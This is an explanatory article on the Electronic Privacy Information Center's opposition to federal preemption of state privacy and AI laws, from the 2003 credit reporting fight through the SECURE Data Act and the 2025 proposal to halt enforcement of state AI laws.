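# EPIC and the coalitions against federal preemption of state AI and privacy laws

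## Federal preemption and EPIC's early campaigns against it, 2003 to 2018

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. For more than two decades, EPIC has opposed preemption that would stop a state from protecting privacy more strictly than Congress does. Its early disputes concerned credit reports, bank records and telephone marketing. Since 2025, when members of Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws on artificial intelligence, EPIC has also defended those laws.

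EPIC was founded in 1994. In its *ABA v. Lockyer Brief*, filed in 2004, it described its purpose as drawing attention to new civil liberties issues and protecting privacy and the First Amendment. Its staff testify before Congress, comment on agency rules, file briefs in lawsuits, request government records and work with state legislators. The current version of EPIC's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* presents a model bill that EPIC wrote with Consumer Reports, based on Connecticut's privacy statute. Alan Butler and Caitriona Fitzgerald now lead the organisation. Captain Compliance's *EPIC Pushes Back Against Proposed SECURE Data Act Over State Privacy Preemption* lists Fitzgerald as deputy director.

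Much of this work takes the form of joint letters. An organiser drafts a letter and circulates it to allied groups, which may ask for changes before signing. The organiser then sends it to the addressee, and the signers publicise it. A letter to members of Congress has no legal force, but a joint comment enters an agency's official record, and a joint amicus ("friend of the court") brief goes before judges. A signer may have worked on the subject for years or may simply have agreed with the draft, so a long list of names is evidence of broad support but poor evidence of who did the work. Counting filings is no more reliable. In July 2005, the World Privacy Forum signed a comment that EPIC led and, on the same day, filed its own, *WPF Comments to the FCC on Telemarketing* (2005), with the same opening sentence.

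### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress may override state rules when it acts within its enumerated powers, and its power over interstate commerce covers the trade in personal information. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a clause in the statute describes the state laws it overrides, and implied when a court infers it from the statute's structure and purpose.

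Implied preemption comes in two forms. In field preemption, federal rules occupy an area so fully that they leave no room for state rules, as in alien registration and nuclear safety. In conflict preemption, it is impossible to obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Courts can block a state law for obstruction even when the federal statute has a savings clause, which lists the state laws it leaves in force. The federal vehicle safety statute preserved "liability under common law", yet in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a state suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with the federal aim of letting manufacturers choose among restraints.

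Campaigners care most about how much Congress leaves to the states. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but lets states pass stronger ones. Ceiling preemption also prohibits stronger state laws.

Suppose a federal statute lets a bank sell a customer's spending records unless the customer objects (an opt-out rule), while one state requires the bank to get permission first (an opt-in rule). A customer in that state throws away the bank's notice without responding. If the federal statute is a floor, the state rule stands and the bank may not sell the records, because the customer never agreed. The bank can obey both laws by waiting for permission. If the statute is a ceiling, the state rule is preempted and the bank may sell them because the customer didn't object. The federal opt-out right is the same in both versions of the statute, which differ only in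 what they provide about state law.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal statute on financial privacy, is an example of a federal floor. It lets customers opt out before a bank shares their data with outside companies. California and Vermont went on to require opt-in.

### EPIC's case for floors

EPIC collected its arguments on a web page called *Privacy Preemption Watch*, which it maintained from the 2003 credit reporting fight until at least 2012. There it argued first from history, calling ceiling preemption "an aberration" in privacy and consumer law and naming eight federal statutes that let states go further, on subjects including wiretapping, video rentals and driving records.

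The Congressional Research Service broadly agreed in August 2025, finding that federal privacy statutes with express preemption clauses mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed. Its examples were the laws on children's online data, financial data, health data, and cable and satellite subscribers. It examined only two of the eight statutes EPIC listed, the financial and cable ones, so its findings support EPIC's general claim better than EPIC's whole list. The exception it identified was the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which since 1996 has preempted a much broader set of state laws. EPIC acknowledged this exception, calling the act "partially preemptive".

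Future of Privacy Forum's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, a survey of twelve statutes passed between 1968 and 2003, rejects the choice between floor and ceiling as too simple. It classifies the federal law on commercial email as very preemptive and the Cable Act as fully preemptive. The Congressional Research Service may differ on the Cable Act only because it discusses just the act's privacy provisions. Not all of EPIC's allies shared its account of the history. Common Dreams (2009) quoted an advocate who complained that preemption had been "the rule, not the exception" in medical privacy, financial privacy and identity theft. That is wrong for medical privacy, because the federal health privacy rules do not preempt state laws that are "more stringent".

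EPIC was right about what Congress has usually done, though "aberration" understates the importance of the exceptions for credit reporting and email. A later Congress is also free to depart from past practice. Even a federal floor can still leave disputes over state law. Federal courts disagree on whether families may sue under state law over conduct that the children's privacy statute already forbids, because that statute bars "inconsistent" state liability and provides no private right to sue.

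EPIC's second argument came from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". EPIC argued that states see new practices early and that others can copy what works. The best evidence is that at least 36 states had passed do-not-call statutes before the national Do-Not-Call Registry of 2003. EPIC also cited a 1996 study of caller ID by Roopali Mukherjee and Rohan Samarajiva, who found that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telephone regulator, had overridden stronger protections in 37 states.

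States can also copy weak laws from one another. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund later graded the 19 comprehensive state privacy laws; nearly half failed and none earned an A. EPIC says that most of them follow a model first drafted by companies such as Amazon. This weakens the claim that states protect people better, but not the case against a federal ceiling, since Maryland could still pass a much stricter law in 2024 regardless of what neighbouring states had done.

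The third argument was accountability. Most states elect their attorneys general, while the president appoints the federal one. If states cannot enforce the law themselves, an industry can leave people with no remedy by persuading Congress to cut a regulator's budget. EPIC's own page includes a counterexample from the 1990s, when tobacco companies found state legislators easier to influence than town councils and used state law to preempt local smoking rules. Closeness to voters helps only if lobbyists have not already influenced the officials, and EPIC's complaint about Amazon suggests that in state capitals they often have.

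### Credit reporting and the deadline of 1 January 2004

The exception in EPIC's history, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, was also the subject of its first big fight of the period. The act governs the files that credit bureaus keep on consumers. In 1996 Congress imposed a temporary ceiling on state laws covering selected subjects, including the duties of firms that supply information to the bureaus, how long negative entries may stay on a report, and the sharing of data among affiliates (companies under common ownership). States could pass stricter laws on these subjects after 1 January 2004 unless Congress acted first.

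In early 2003, EPIC's legislative counsel, Chris Hoofnagle, argued at a bankers' conference that Congress should take no action on preemption. The National Association of Attorneys General had passed a resolution against preemption in December 2002. In the Senate, Tim Johnson of South Dakota introduced a bill to make the existing federal limit on state laws permanent. A House bill would also have barred states from regulating information sharing among financial firms.

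EPIC lost late in 2003, when Congress passed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003) records that the act made the expiring preemptions permanent, and according to Mondaq's *The FACT Act's Effect on Federal Preemption* it also extended them. In January 2004, too late to affect the vote, EPIC released Treasury Department records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. By EPIC's reading, the department had decided to back preemption a year earlier with little or no debate about the public's interest, and had consulted two consumer-oriented advocates and many industry representatives.

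The defeat still left states some room to act. The advocate in Common Dreams said that campaigners had kept open "a narrow window" for state action on identity theft, and Consumers Union (2013), in a guide for policymakers, argued that states could still do a good deal. How much state law the FCRA preempts remains in dispute. Several federal appeals courts have read its preemption provisions narrowly, and in 2023 one upheld a Nevada law that makes collectors wait sixty days before reporting medical debt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also read them narrowly in 2022 but reversed itself in October 2025, though NCLC's *What CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong* points out that the new interpretation has no direct effect on state laws.

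### California's SB 1 in the courts, 2004 to 2009

California's governor signed the Financial Information Privacy Act, or SB 1, in August 2003, months before Congress made the credit reporting ceiling permanent. SB 1 requires financial firms to get a customer's opt-in consent before sharing data with unaffiliated companies, and to let customers opt out of sharing with affiliates. Three banking associations sued in April 2004, challenging only the affiliate opt-out. The federal financial privacy act set a minimum that states could exceed, but the federal credit reporting act set a ceiling that covered affiliate sharing.

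Judge Morrison England upheld the opt-out on 30 June 2004, and SB 1 took effect the next day. The banks appealed. CU Times' *NCUA Joins Other Federal Agencies in Filing Amicus Brief on California* (2004) reported that six federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Trade Commission, filed a joint brief supporting the banks.

EPIC responded in September 2004 with an amicus brief on behalf of nine groups, including itself, and the newsletter publisher Evan Hendricks. EPIC describes the brief as its own, joined by a coalition of groups "representing 41 million individuals". More than 35 million of those were members of AARP, the organisation for older Americans. The brief argued that the federal ceiling covers only "consumer reports", and that a wider reading would strike down state laws unrelated to credit reporting. It also argued that, in practice, every transfer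 of a customer's details between affiliates exposed them to more employees who might steal them. Citigroup had 1,630 affiliates, according to a figure given in Congress.

In June 2005 a Ninth Circuit panel, in an opinion by Judge William Fletcher, held that federal law preempted the opt-out for information covered by the credit reporting act, and sent the case back to determine whether any of the opt-out survived. Judge England decided in October 2005 that none did. On 4 September 2008 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. The ruling revived the opt-out for information outside consumer reports, as Proskauer's *California's Financial Information Privacy Act Affiliate Sharing Provisions Narrowly Survive Complete Preemption* (2008) explained.

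The banks asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. This time the federal government opposed them, and President Obama's Justice Department advised the justices to leave SB 1 in place. The justices refused review on 29 June 2009, as EPIC's *Supreme Court Maintains California Financial Privacy Law* (2009) correctly reported. An older version of EPIC's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* describes the Court as "ultimately" upholding the statute, which overstates the result, because a refusal of review leaves the lower ruling standing without deciding its merits. Californians kept an opt-out narrower than the one their legislature had passed, along with the opt-in rule, which the banks had never challenged.

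### The telemarketing appeal of July 2005

While SB 1 was before the courts, a similar dispute began at the FCC. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 preserves stricter state rules on calls within a state but does not address state rules on calls from outside. In 2003 the FCC said that it would judge conflicts case by case, but warned that stricter state rules on interstate calls would "almost certainly" conflict with its own. In April 2005, 33 organisations filed a petition with the commission. According to the FCC's notice (2005), they argued that it had exclusive jurisdiction over interstate telemarketing and did not need to proceed case by case.

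Other petitions named individual states, and EPIC's *Anti-Telemarketing Laws Under Attack* lists five. New Jersey, Indiana and Wisconsin did not recognise the federal exemption that lets a business call existing customers on the Do-Not-Call list for 18 months after a purchase. According to EPIC, buying a cup of coffee was enough to qualify as a purchase. Florida and North Dakota banned prerecorded sales calls.

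EPIC led the reply, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, a joint comment to the FCC dated 29 July 2005. Eleven other consumer and privacy groups signed it, and Hoofnagle's name comes first among the signatures. The groups argued that Congress had never shown the "clear and manifest" purpose that courts look for before they displace traditional state powers. They noted that the word "uniform" appears nowhere in the 1991 act, and that the commission had based its belief in a uniform national scheme on one senator's floor remark.

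The groups also answered the industry's main practical complaint, that a "patchwork" of state laws costs too much to follow. They argued that marketers who already sorted households into dozens of lifestyle clusters could also sort them by state. The American Teleservices Association, one of the petitioners, was itself selling a guide to state and federal rules with the slogan "DO-NOT-CALL made simple". The groups' argument works better for telephones than for other media. As the Future of Privacy Forum observes, a residential number in 1991 indicated its owner's state, but an email address does not.

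The states kept their laws, but no ruling upheld EPIC's position. Fifteen years later the petitions were still pending. In *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks to Determine Parties' Continuing Interest* (2020), the FCC proposed to dismiss ten of them as apparently moot, including the one from the 33 organisations. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2021) reported that nine petitioners did not object and that the bureau dismissed their petitions on 17 December 2020. The tenth, which Mark Boling filed in 2003, was still on the commission's list for dismissal in August 2026. It is hard to say how much the joint comment helped the states keep their laws, because ten senators had also written to the FCC and EPIC itself credited state attorneys general with leading the opposition.

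### The letter of December 2018

By 2018 the argument had moved from particular industries to consumer data in general. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act that summer, and technology companies began asking Congress for a national law that would override such statutes. On 13 December 2018 sixteen consumer, privacy and civil rights groups wrote to the members of Congress. They supported a federal baseline, promised to oppose any bill that preempted stronger state laws, and warned that such a bill would probably leave people worse off than no federal law. The state laws they cited included Illinois's rules on biometric data and the data breach laws of all fifty states. They also raised a newer concern, that a broadly worded privacy bill could accidentally wipe out state civil rights protections in housing, jobs and schools.

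EPIC signed this letter but probably did not organise it. The copy published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018) lists Kristen Strader at Public Citizen and Adam Schwartz at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, as the contacts for replies. Public Citizen announced the letter to the press the same day in *Consumer, Privacy, Civil Rights Groups Tell Congress That States Must Have Power* (2018). EFF also published a post, in which it recalled making a similar argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. But EPIC clearly influenced the text. The letter's paragraph on the history of federal privacy law matches *Privacy Preemption Watch* almost word for word and lists the same eight statutes in the same order.

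The letter did not address a particular bill, so its effect can't be judged by a vote. By August 2025, at least 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, but Congress still had not passed one. Nothing shows that the letter caused this stalemate. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, given to a House committee in 2026, repeated the letter's central warning that weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal privacy law.

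## Three federal privacy bills and when EPIC accepts preemption

By signing the December 2018 letter, EPIC promised to oppose any federal bill that preempted stronger state privacy laws. Yet in 2022 it testified in favour of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which would have barred states from setting stronger general consumer privacy rules. In 2024 EPIC welcomed a similar bill, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), until House leaders rewrote it. In 2026 it opposed the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) from the start. All three bills preempted state law, so preemption alone cannot explain EPIC's choices.

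### What the bills would require

Data minimization is a legal limit on what personal data a company may collect and how it may use them. Sensitive data, such as health records, fingerprints and precise location, get stricter protection. A private right of action lets an individual sue a company that breaks the law instead of waiting for a regulator to act. The preemption clause determines which state laws the federal law overrides, and changing two or three words can put many more of them at risk.

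| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (spring 2024 draft) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Only data reasonably necessary for a product the person requested or for a listed purpose | Only data "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to a requested product or a listed purpose | Only data reasonably necessary for purposes the company has disclosed |
| Sensitive data | Collection only if strictly necessary or for a listed purpose; opt-in consent for most transfers to third parties | Additional protections; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may add categories | Opt-in consent, which also permits sale |
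| Right to sue | Yes, after two years, for actual losses; small businesses exempt | Yes, immediately, for actual losses | None |
| State laws preempted | Those on the issues the bill covers, with many exceptions | Those on issues "covered by" the bill, with listed exceptions | Any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act" |

APRA's definition of sensitive data was broad. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that it included any information about a person under 17.

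EPIC cares most about data minimization. For example, ADPPA would have prohibited a recipe app's owner from recording which other apps are on each user's phone, unless a listed purpose covered it, because nobody needs that record to look up a recipe. Under the SECURE Data Act, the owner could record this after disclosing the purpose in a privacy policy. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a similar rule and calls it an "exploitable standard".

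### Why EPIC supported ADPPA

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce voted 53 to 2 in favour of ADPPA on 20 July 2022 (*Committee on Energy and Commerce, Full Committee Markup Action Sheet*, 2022). Less than three weeks later, EPIC's two leaders, Fitzgerald and Butler (2022), explained their support in *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. They wrote that they would have preferred a floor, but in more than two decades no comprehensive bill with a floor had reached even a committee vote in either chamber. ADPPA had gone further because it was a compromise, with a restricted right to sue and a ceiling with exceptions.

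They would accept preemption only if the federal law offered more protection than existing state laws and was "resilient" as technology and business practices changed. They judged that ADPPA met both conditions.

They compared ADPPA with California's statute, one of the strongest state privacy laws. They argued that ADPPA's data minimization rule was more specific and that the bill restricted sensitive data by default, whereas California left it to people to opt out. ADPPA also prohibited uses of data that discriminate by race, sex or disability, even unintentionally. It would protect more than 330 million people, while California's law directly protected only the state's 39 million.

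There was less evidence of resilience. States could still legislate on issues the bill didn't cover, and the FTC could add categories of sensitive data by regulation. But in June, Fitzgerald (2022), in *Hearing on Protecting America’s Consumers*, had asked Congress to let the FTC write rules on data minimization and preemption too, and the draft didn't give it that power.

### California's objections

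The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, voted unanimously in July 2022 to oppose ADPPA and called for a federal floor instead. In August, Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), the group behind the state's 2020 privacy ballot measure, published a point-by-point reply to EPIC's comparison. EPIC had rated ADPPA more protective on at least eight subjects, and the group fully agreed on two of them, the ban on targeted advertising to minors and a system that would let a person ask every registered data broker to delete their data with one request.

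The group objected mainly that California's protections were harder to undo, because the ballot measure bars the state legislature from weakening them. Congress could weaken ADPPA by an ordinary vote, leaving Californians with no state law to fall back on. EPIC had conceded this advantage in its own chart. Fitzgerald and Butler answered that a later Congress could preempt California with a weaker law whether or not ADPPA passed. House Republicans proposed such a law four years later.

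The group had the stronger argument on lawsuits. California lets victims of a data breach claim between $100 and $750 each without showing harm. ADPPA covered many more kinds of violation but allowed compensation only for proven losses, and few people can prove that a breach led to an identity theft months later. Fitzgerald herself had asked Congress to add fixed damages to the bill.

The group also found loopholes in the list of permitted purposes, which included targeted advertising and improving a product. A pregnancy app might cite product improvement to justify sharing data with Facebook. ADPPA exempted firms working for government agencies from requests to see or delete data, so Californians would have lost a way to find out what a phone company was telling the police. California's agency can audit companies, but the bill gave regulators no such power.

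None of this helped people in states without a privacy law, and the group said it was "saddened" to oppose a bill that would give them rights. A federal minimum that states could exceed would have satisfied both sides. They disagreed mainly about whether rejecting a bill that barred stronger state laws was worth the risk of getting no federal law.

No federal law passed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed ADPPA because she considered its enforcement weak, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Provide Early Analysis of the American Privacy Rights Act*. In Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), a privacy lawyer says that opposition to preemption from lawmakers in California and other states also helped defeat some of the earlier bills.

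### APRA and the two letters of June 2024

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released APRA on 7 April 2024. EPIC's response was more guarded than in 2022. In a letter of 17 April, EPIC (2024) praised the data minimization rule and repeated its two conditions almost word for word, but did not say that APRA met them. By then, more than a dozen states had comprehensive laws, and Maryland had just passed one that borrowed from ADPPA. EPIC warned that businesses would struggle to follow the preemption compromise and that courts would struggle to interpret it. It suggested copying the Clean Air Act by letting a state seek a waiver of preemption if it could show that its law protected privacy better. EPIC still commended the House subcommittee that approved the draft on 23 May.

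Other advocates objected to the ceiling itself. EFF's *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA’s Approach to Preemption* (2024) is a letter to House members, dated 17 June, with 56 signers. The national American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) probably organised it, since the only contact address is there, and ten of its state and regional affiliates signed. EFF, Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG also signed, but EPIC did not. Many signers took no position on APRA as a whole.

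Their argument depended on the words "covered by". Because APRA covered nearly every use of personal data in every industry, it could preempt laws that few people think of as privacy statutes, such as Colorado's requirement that companies assess the effects of AI systems used in hiring or lending. APRA made an exception for state laws on "health information", but a prosecutor investigating an abortion might want travel bookings and text messages. California, New York and Illinois restrict the disclosure of such records in these cases, and a court might decide that the exception does not cover those restrictions.

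The signers also pointed out that the Supreme Court does not apply its usual presumption against preemption when a statute has an express preemption clause. EPIC had relied on that presumption in its 2005 telemarketing comment. The letter shows that APRA's wording invited years of litigation, but it does not show that the states would have lost each case.

A few days later, the House committee circulated a new draft. Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) reported that it dropped the section on civil rights and algorithms, including the ban on discriminatory uses of data and the required impact assessments. The ACLU, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law organised the *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), dated 25 June. Like the letter on preemption, it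 has 56 signers, but only three signed both. The letter asked for a delay and stated that the bill "should not advance" unless the committee restored the missing provisions.

EPIC (2024) signed this letter, which it said others had led. So it ended up opposing APRA unless the committee restored the civil rights protections. The letter did not mention the ceiling. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) went further and called the new draft "worse than no bill", partly because it would preempt state consumer laws. The committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, and APRA never became law. When Fitzgerald told Congress in 2026 that EPIC had "supported" both ADPPA and APRA, she left out how EPIC's support for APRA had ended.

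### The SECURE Data Act and Maryland's ban

John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act on 21 April 2026. At a House subcommittee hearing on 3 June, Fitzgerald repeated the 2018 letter's warning about weak rules with broad preemption and listed the bill's gaps. Companies could collect whatever data they liked if they disclosed it. Individuals could not sue, and regulators would have to give a company notice and 45 days to fix a violation before taking action. The bill also would not require companies to honour the browser setting that tells every website not to sell a person's data, although twelve states with 80 million residents already require this.

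Fitzgerald overstated the comparison when she said that the bill was weaker than "the weakest state law". She later said that it was weaker than nearly all state laws. The bill would also require companies to get a parent's verified consent before processing a teenager's data, a strict rule that she criticised as unworkable.

Maryland's privacy law, which took effect on 1 October 2025, illustrates her objection to the preemption clause. Suppose a woman in Baltimore uses a fertility app, and a data broker offers to buy its records. Maryland prohibits the sale of sensitive data, so the company must refuse. The SECURE Data Act would allow the sale if the woman consented. On Fitzgerald's reading, the company would not have to ask her about the sale separately, and accepting its general terms might count as consent.

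Suppose the bill passes, the woman taps "accept", the company sells her records and Maryland sues. If the federal law were a floor, Maryland's stricter rule would stand. If the law had no preemption clause, a court would look for a conflict, and the company could obey both laws by not selling. Under "relating to" preemption, the ability to obey both wouldn't matter, because the court would ask whether Maryland's ban relates to a provision of the federal act. The act regulates consent to use sensitive data, and the ban regulates the sale of the same data, so the ban would almost certainly be preempted. Maryland's attorney general could then enforce only the federal consent rule.

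Fitzgerald noted that the Supreme Court has called such language "deliberately expansive". She attached a list of state laws that EPIC believes the clause would preempt, including robocall limits, data breach laws in all fifty states and civil rights laws as applied to discriminatory uses of data. The list probably includes some laws that would survive. In *New York State Conference of Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers Insurance Co.* (1995), the Court refused to read "relate to" literally in the federal law on employee benefits, because the phrase would then have no limit. Maryland's ban is much more likely to be preempted than a general civil rights statute, since it regulates the same practice as the bill.

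### The cost of a patchwork

Supporters of the bill argue that differing state laws cost businesses too much. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, called the laws of 22 states a "confusing" patchwork that leaves people elsewhere unprotected, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). State and local chambers wrote in a joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that small businesses suffer most. A small online shop may have customers in as many states as a large company but lack the lawyers to track each state's definitions and deadlines. The national Chamber also opposes private lawsuits, arguing that courts in different districts would interpret the same federal law differently.

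EPIC answered the patchwork argument in comments to a House Republican working group in 2025. It wrote that most state laws already share a framework and differ mainly in how far they limit data collection. EPIC argued that if Congress set a floor above the existing state laws, companies that met it would also meet the state standards, and states would have little reason to legislate again until technology changed.

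The Chamber's own figures support the first part of this reply. Its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* counts 20 states that have enacted what it calls the "Consensus Privacy Approach", which suggests that much of the patchwork is fairly uniform. But the differences are growing. Quinlan reports that Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware have amended their laws, adding rules on topics such as location data and facial recognition, and that Delaware will require businesses to investigate the third parties that receive personal data.

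Fitzgerald also testified that older federal floors had not produced "a wave" of state laws on the same subjects. That is hard to reconcile with EPIC's comments from the previous year, which list state laws on wiretapping, video rentals, credit reporting and cable records, all subjects those federal statutes cover. EPIC is more convincing on the remedy than on the size of the problem. A high federal standard would reduce compliance costs without removing protections, while the SECURE Data Act would reduce them partly by removing rules that some states consider necessary.

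The bill has made no progress since the hearing. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists eleven sponsors, all Republicans, and no action since the bill was referred to committee. When the committee announced votes on 29 bills in July, the SECURE Data Act was not among them. In September the privacy specialist Cobun Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

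EPIC does not appear to have organised a joint letter against the SECURE Data Act. It issued its own statement in April and sent Fitzgerald to testify, and the Leadership Conference wrote separately. Supporters organised at least two joint letters. INCOMPAS (2026), a communications trade association, sent one with seven other industry groups, and Americans for Tax Reform's *23 Center-Right Groups Urge House Committee to Advance SECURE Data Act* announced another. Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposed the bill because it would impose a ceiling on state protections, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

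### Who decides which law is stronger

EPIC's positions imply that it will accept a ceiling if the federal rules are stronger overall than existing state law and likely to stay adequate as technology changes, and if the bill keeps a private right of action and civil rights protections. EPIC stated the first two conditions in 2022 and 2024. The other two can be inferred from what it praised in ADPPA and refused to give up in APRA. The SECURE Data Act meets almost none of these conditions.

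EPIC has applied this test fairly consistently since 2022, but the test does not fit EPIC's 2018 promise to oppose any bill that preempted stronger state laws. That promise would seem to rule out supporting ADPPA, because EPIC's own chart rated California's law stronger on four subjects, including limits on charging customers more for privacy. EPIC instead compared the whole bill with the whole of California's law and considered the people in other states who would gain. That is a defensible way to judge a compromise, but supporting the bill meant asking Californians to give up specific rights for other people's benefit.

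Maryland shows how hard it is to predict whether a federal law will last. According to EPIC's chart, ADPPA would have let companies transfer sensitive data to third parties with opt-in consent. Less than two years after the committee vote, Maryland banned the sale of such data altogether. If ADPPA had become law in 2022, its preemption of state laws might have prevented that ban. Maryland did take its data minimization rule from ADPPA, though.

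A ceiling, unlike a floor, requires a judgment about which law is better overall. Congress makes that judgment once, when it passes the law, on the advice of groups that may disagree as sharply as EPIC and the Californians did. Courts then decide whether a state law concerns the same subject, regardless of how strong it is. EPIC's waiver proposal would have let states reopen the question, but EPIC did not specify in its letter to the committee who would rule on their requests. If a federal agency did, states would depend on an administration's willingness to grant them.

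## The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state artificial intelligence laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that President Trump championed. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 would have given people new federal rights in exchange for some of their state ones, but the moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked. EPIC opposed it from May until the Senate removed it on 1 July.

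### The House text and the budget rules

Section 43201(c) of the House bill prohibited states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Before the full House voted, the sponsors limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

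The sponsors chose a reconciliation bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy aim, and a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to link the ban to the budget by arguing that it would "safeguard" $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with AI. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) warned that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, might reject the provision anyway.

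### The broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal grants. Under his draft of 5 June, states that enforced AI laws could lose grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. The parliamentarian accepted the condition on 21 June. According to Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group, she then reconsidered and made the sponsors state more clearly that it applied only to $500 million in new money for AI. She approved the revised provision on 27 June. By then Cruz was calling the moratorium a "temporary pause".

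Cruz maintained that the new fund was optional and that a state could decline it and keep its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. The federal government had committed that money to the states, which had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* pointed out that the draft blocked new commitments "under this section" until a state certified that it would comply. She read "this section" as the entire broadband statute.

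Cantwell's example was Utah, which had a $317 million grant and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law or have its grant frozen, even if it never asked for new money. On Cruz's reading, Utah could have refused the new money and kept both the grant and the law.

Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that Cruz's office did accept that a state which took the new money could lose its old grant. If Congress had divided the new fund in the same proportions as the old one, Utah would have risked $317 million for less than $4 million. Opponents warned that states that refused the new money could lose their old grants too, but this relied on a disputed reading of the proposal.

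### Privacy laws and automated decisions

Many state privacy laws cover automated decisions, so the moratorium would have blocked parts of them. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed 17 states that let people opt out of profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's health or finances. If a rental website in one of those states ignored a woman's request to stop predicting whether she would pay on time, the moratorium would have kept the state attorney general from enforcing her opt-out. The attorney general could still have enforced her right to have her data deleted.

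Cantwell therefore thought the moratorium was unlikely to preempt privacy laws entirely. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) told senators that it could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws", a claim that is hard to support from the text. The California Privacy Protection Agency and six state attorneys general made a more careful case in a letter of 23 June, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). They wrote that the moratorium threatened people's rights over automated decisions and would leave the law uncertain.

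### The five-year compromise and the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. She worried about its effect on child safety laws and on her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives people control over the use of their voices, including computer simulations of them. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt several kinds of "generally applicable" law, including laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

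EPIC (2025) rejected the compromise the next day, using the ELVIS Act as its example. If Tennessee had taken a share of the new fund and a Nashville singer then sued a company whose software imitated her voice, the company would argue that the pause barred Tennessee from applying the act. The singer would reply that the exemption expressly covered laws protecting a person's voice. The court would then have to consider the act's burden on AI companies, which looks disproportionate. Tennessee wrote the act in response to AI imitation, so nearly all the cost of obeying it falls on them. The singer could therefore lose even though the exemption listed the kind of law she was relying on.

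EPIC said only that the compromise "arguably" had this effect. Arnold and Bullock (2025) had reached the same conclusion the evening before in *The AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They noted that a comma separated the burden test from the list of exempt laws, which suggested that the test applied to everything on the list. The previous draft had exempted generally applicable laws without this test. They concluded that the compromise might even have made some laws more vulnerable, including those on facial recognition and data protection.

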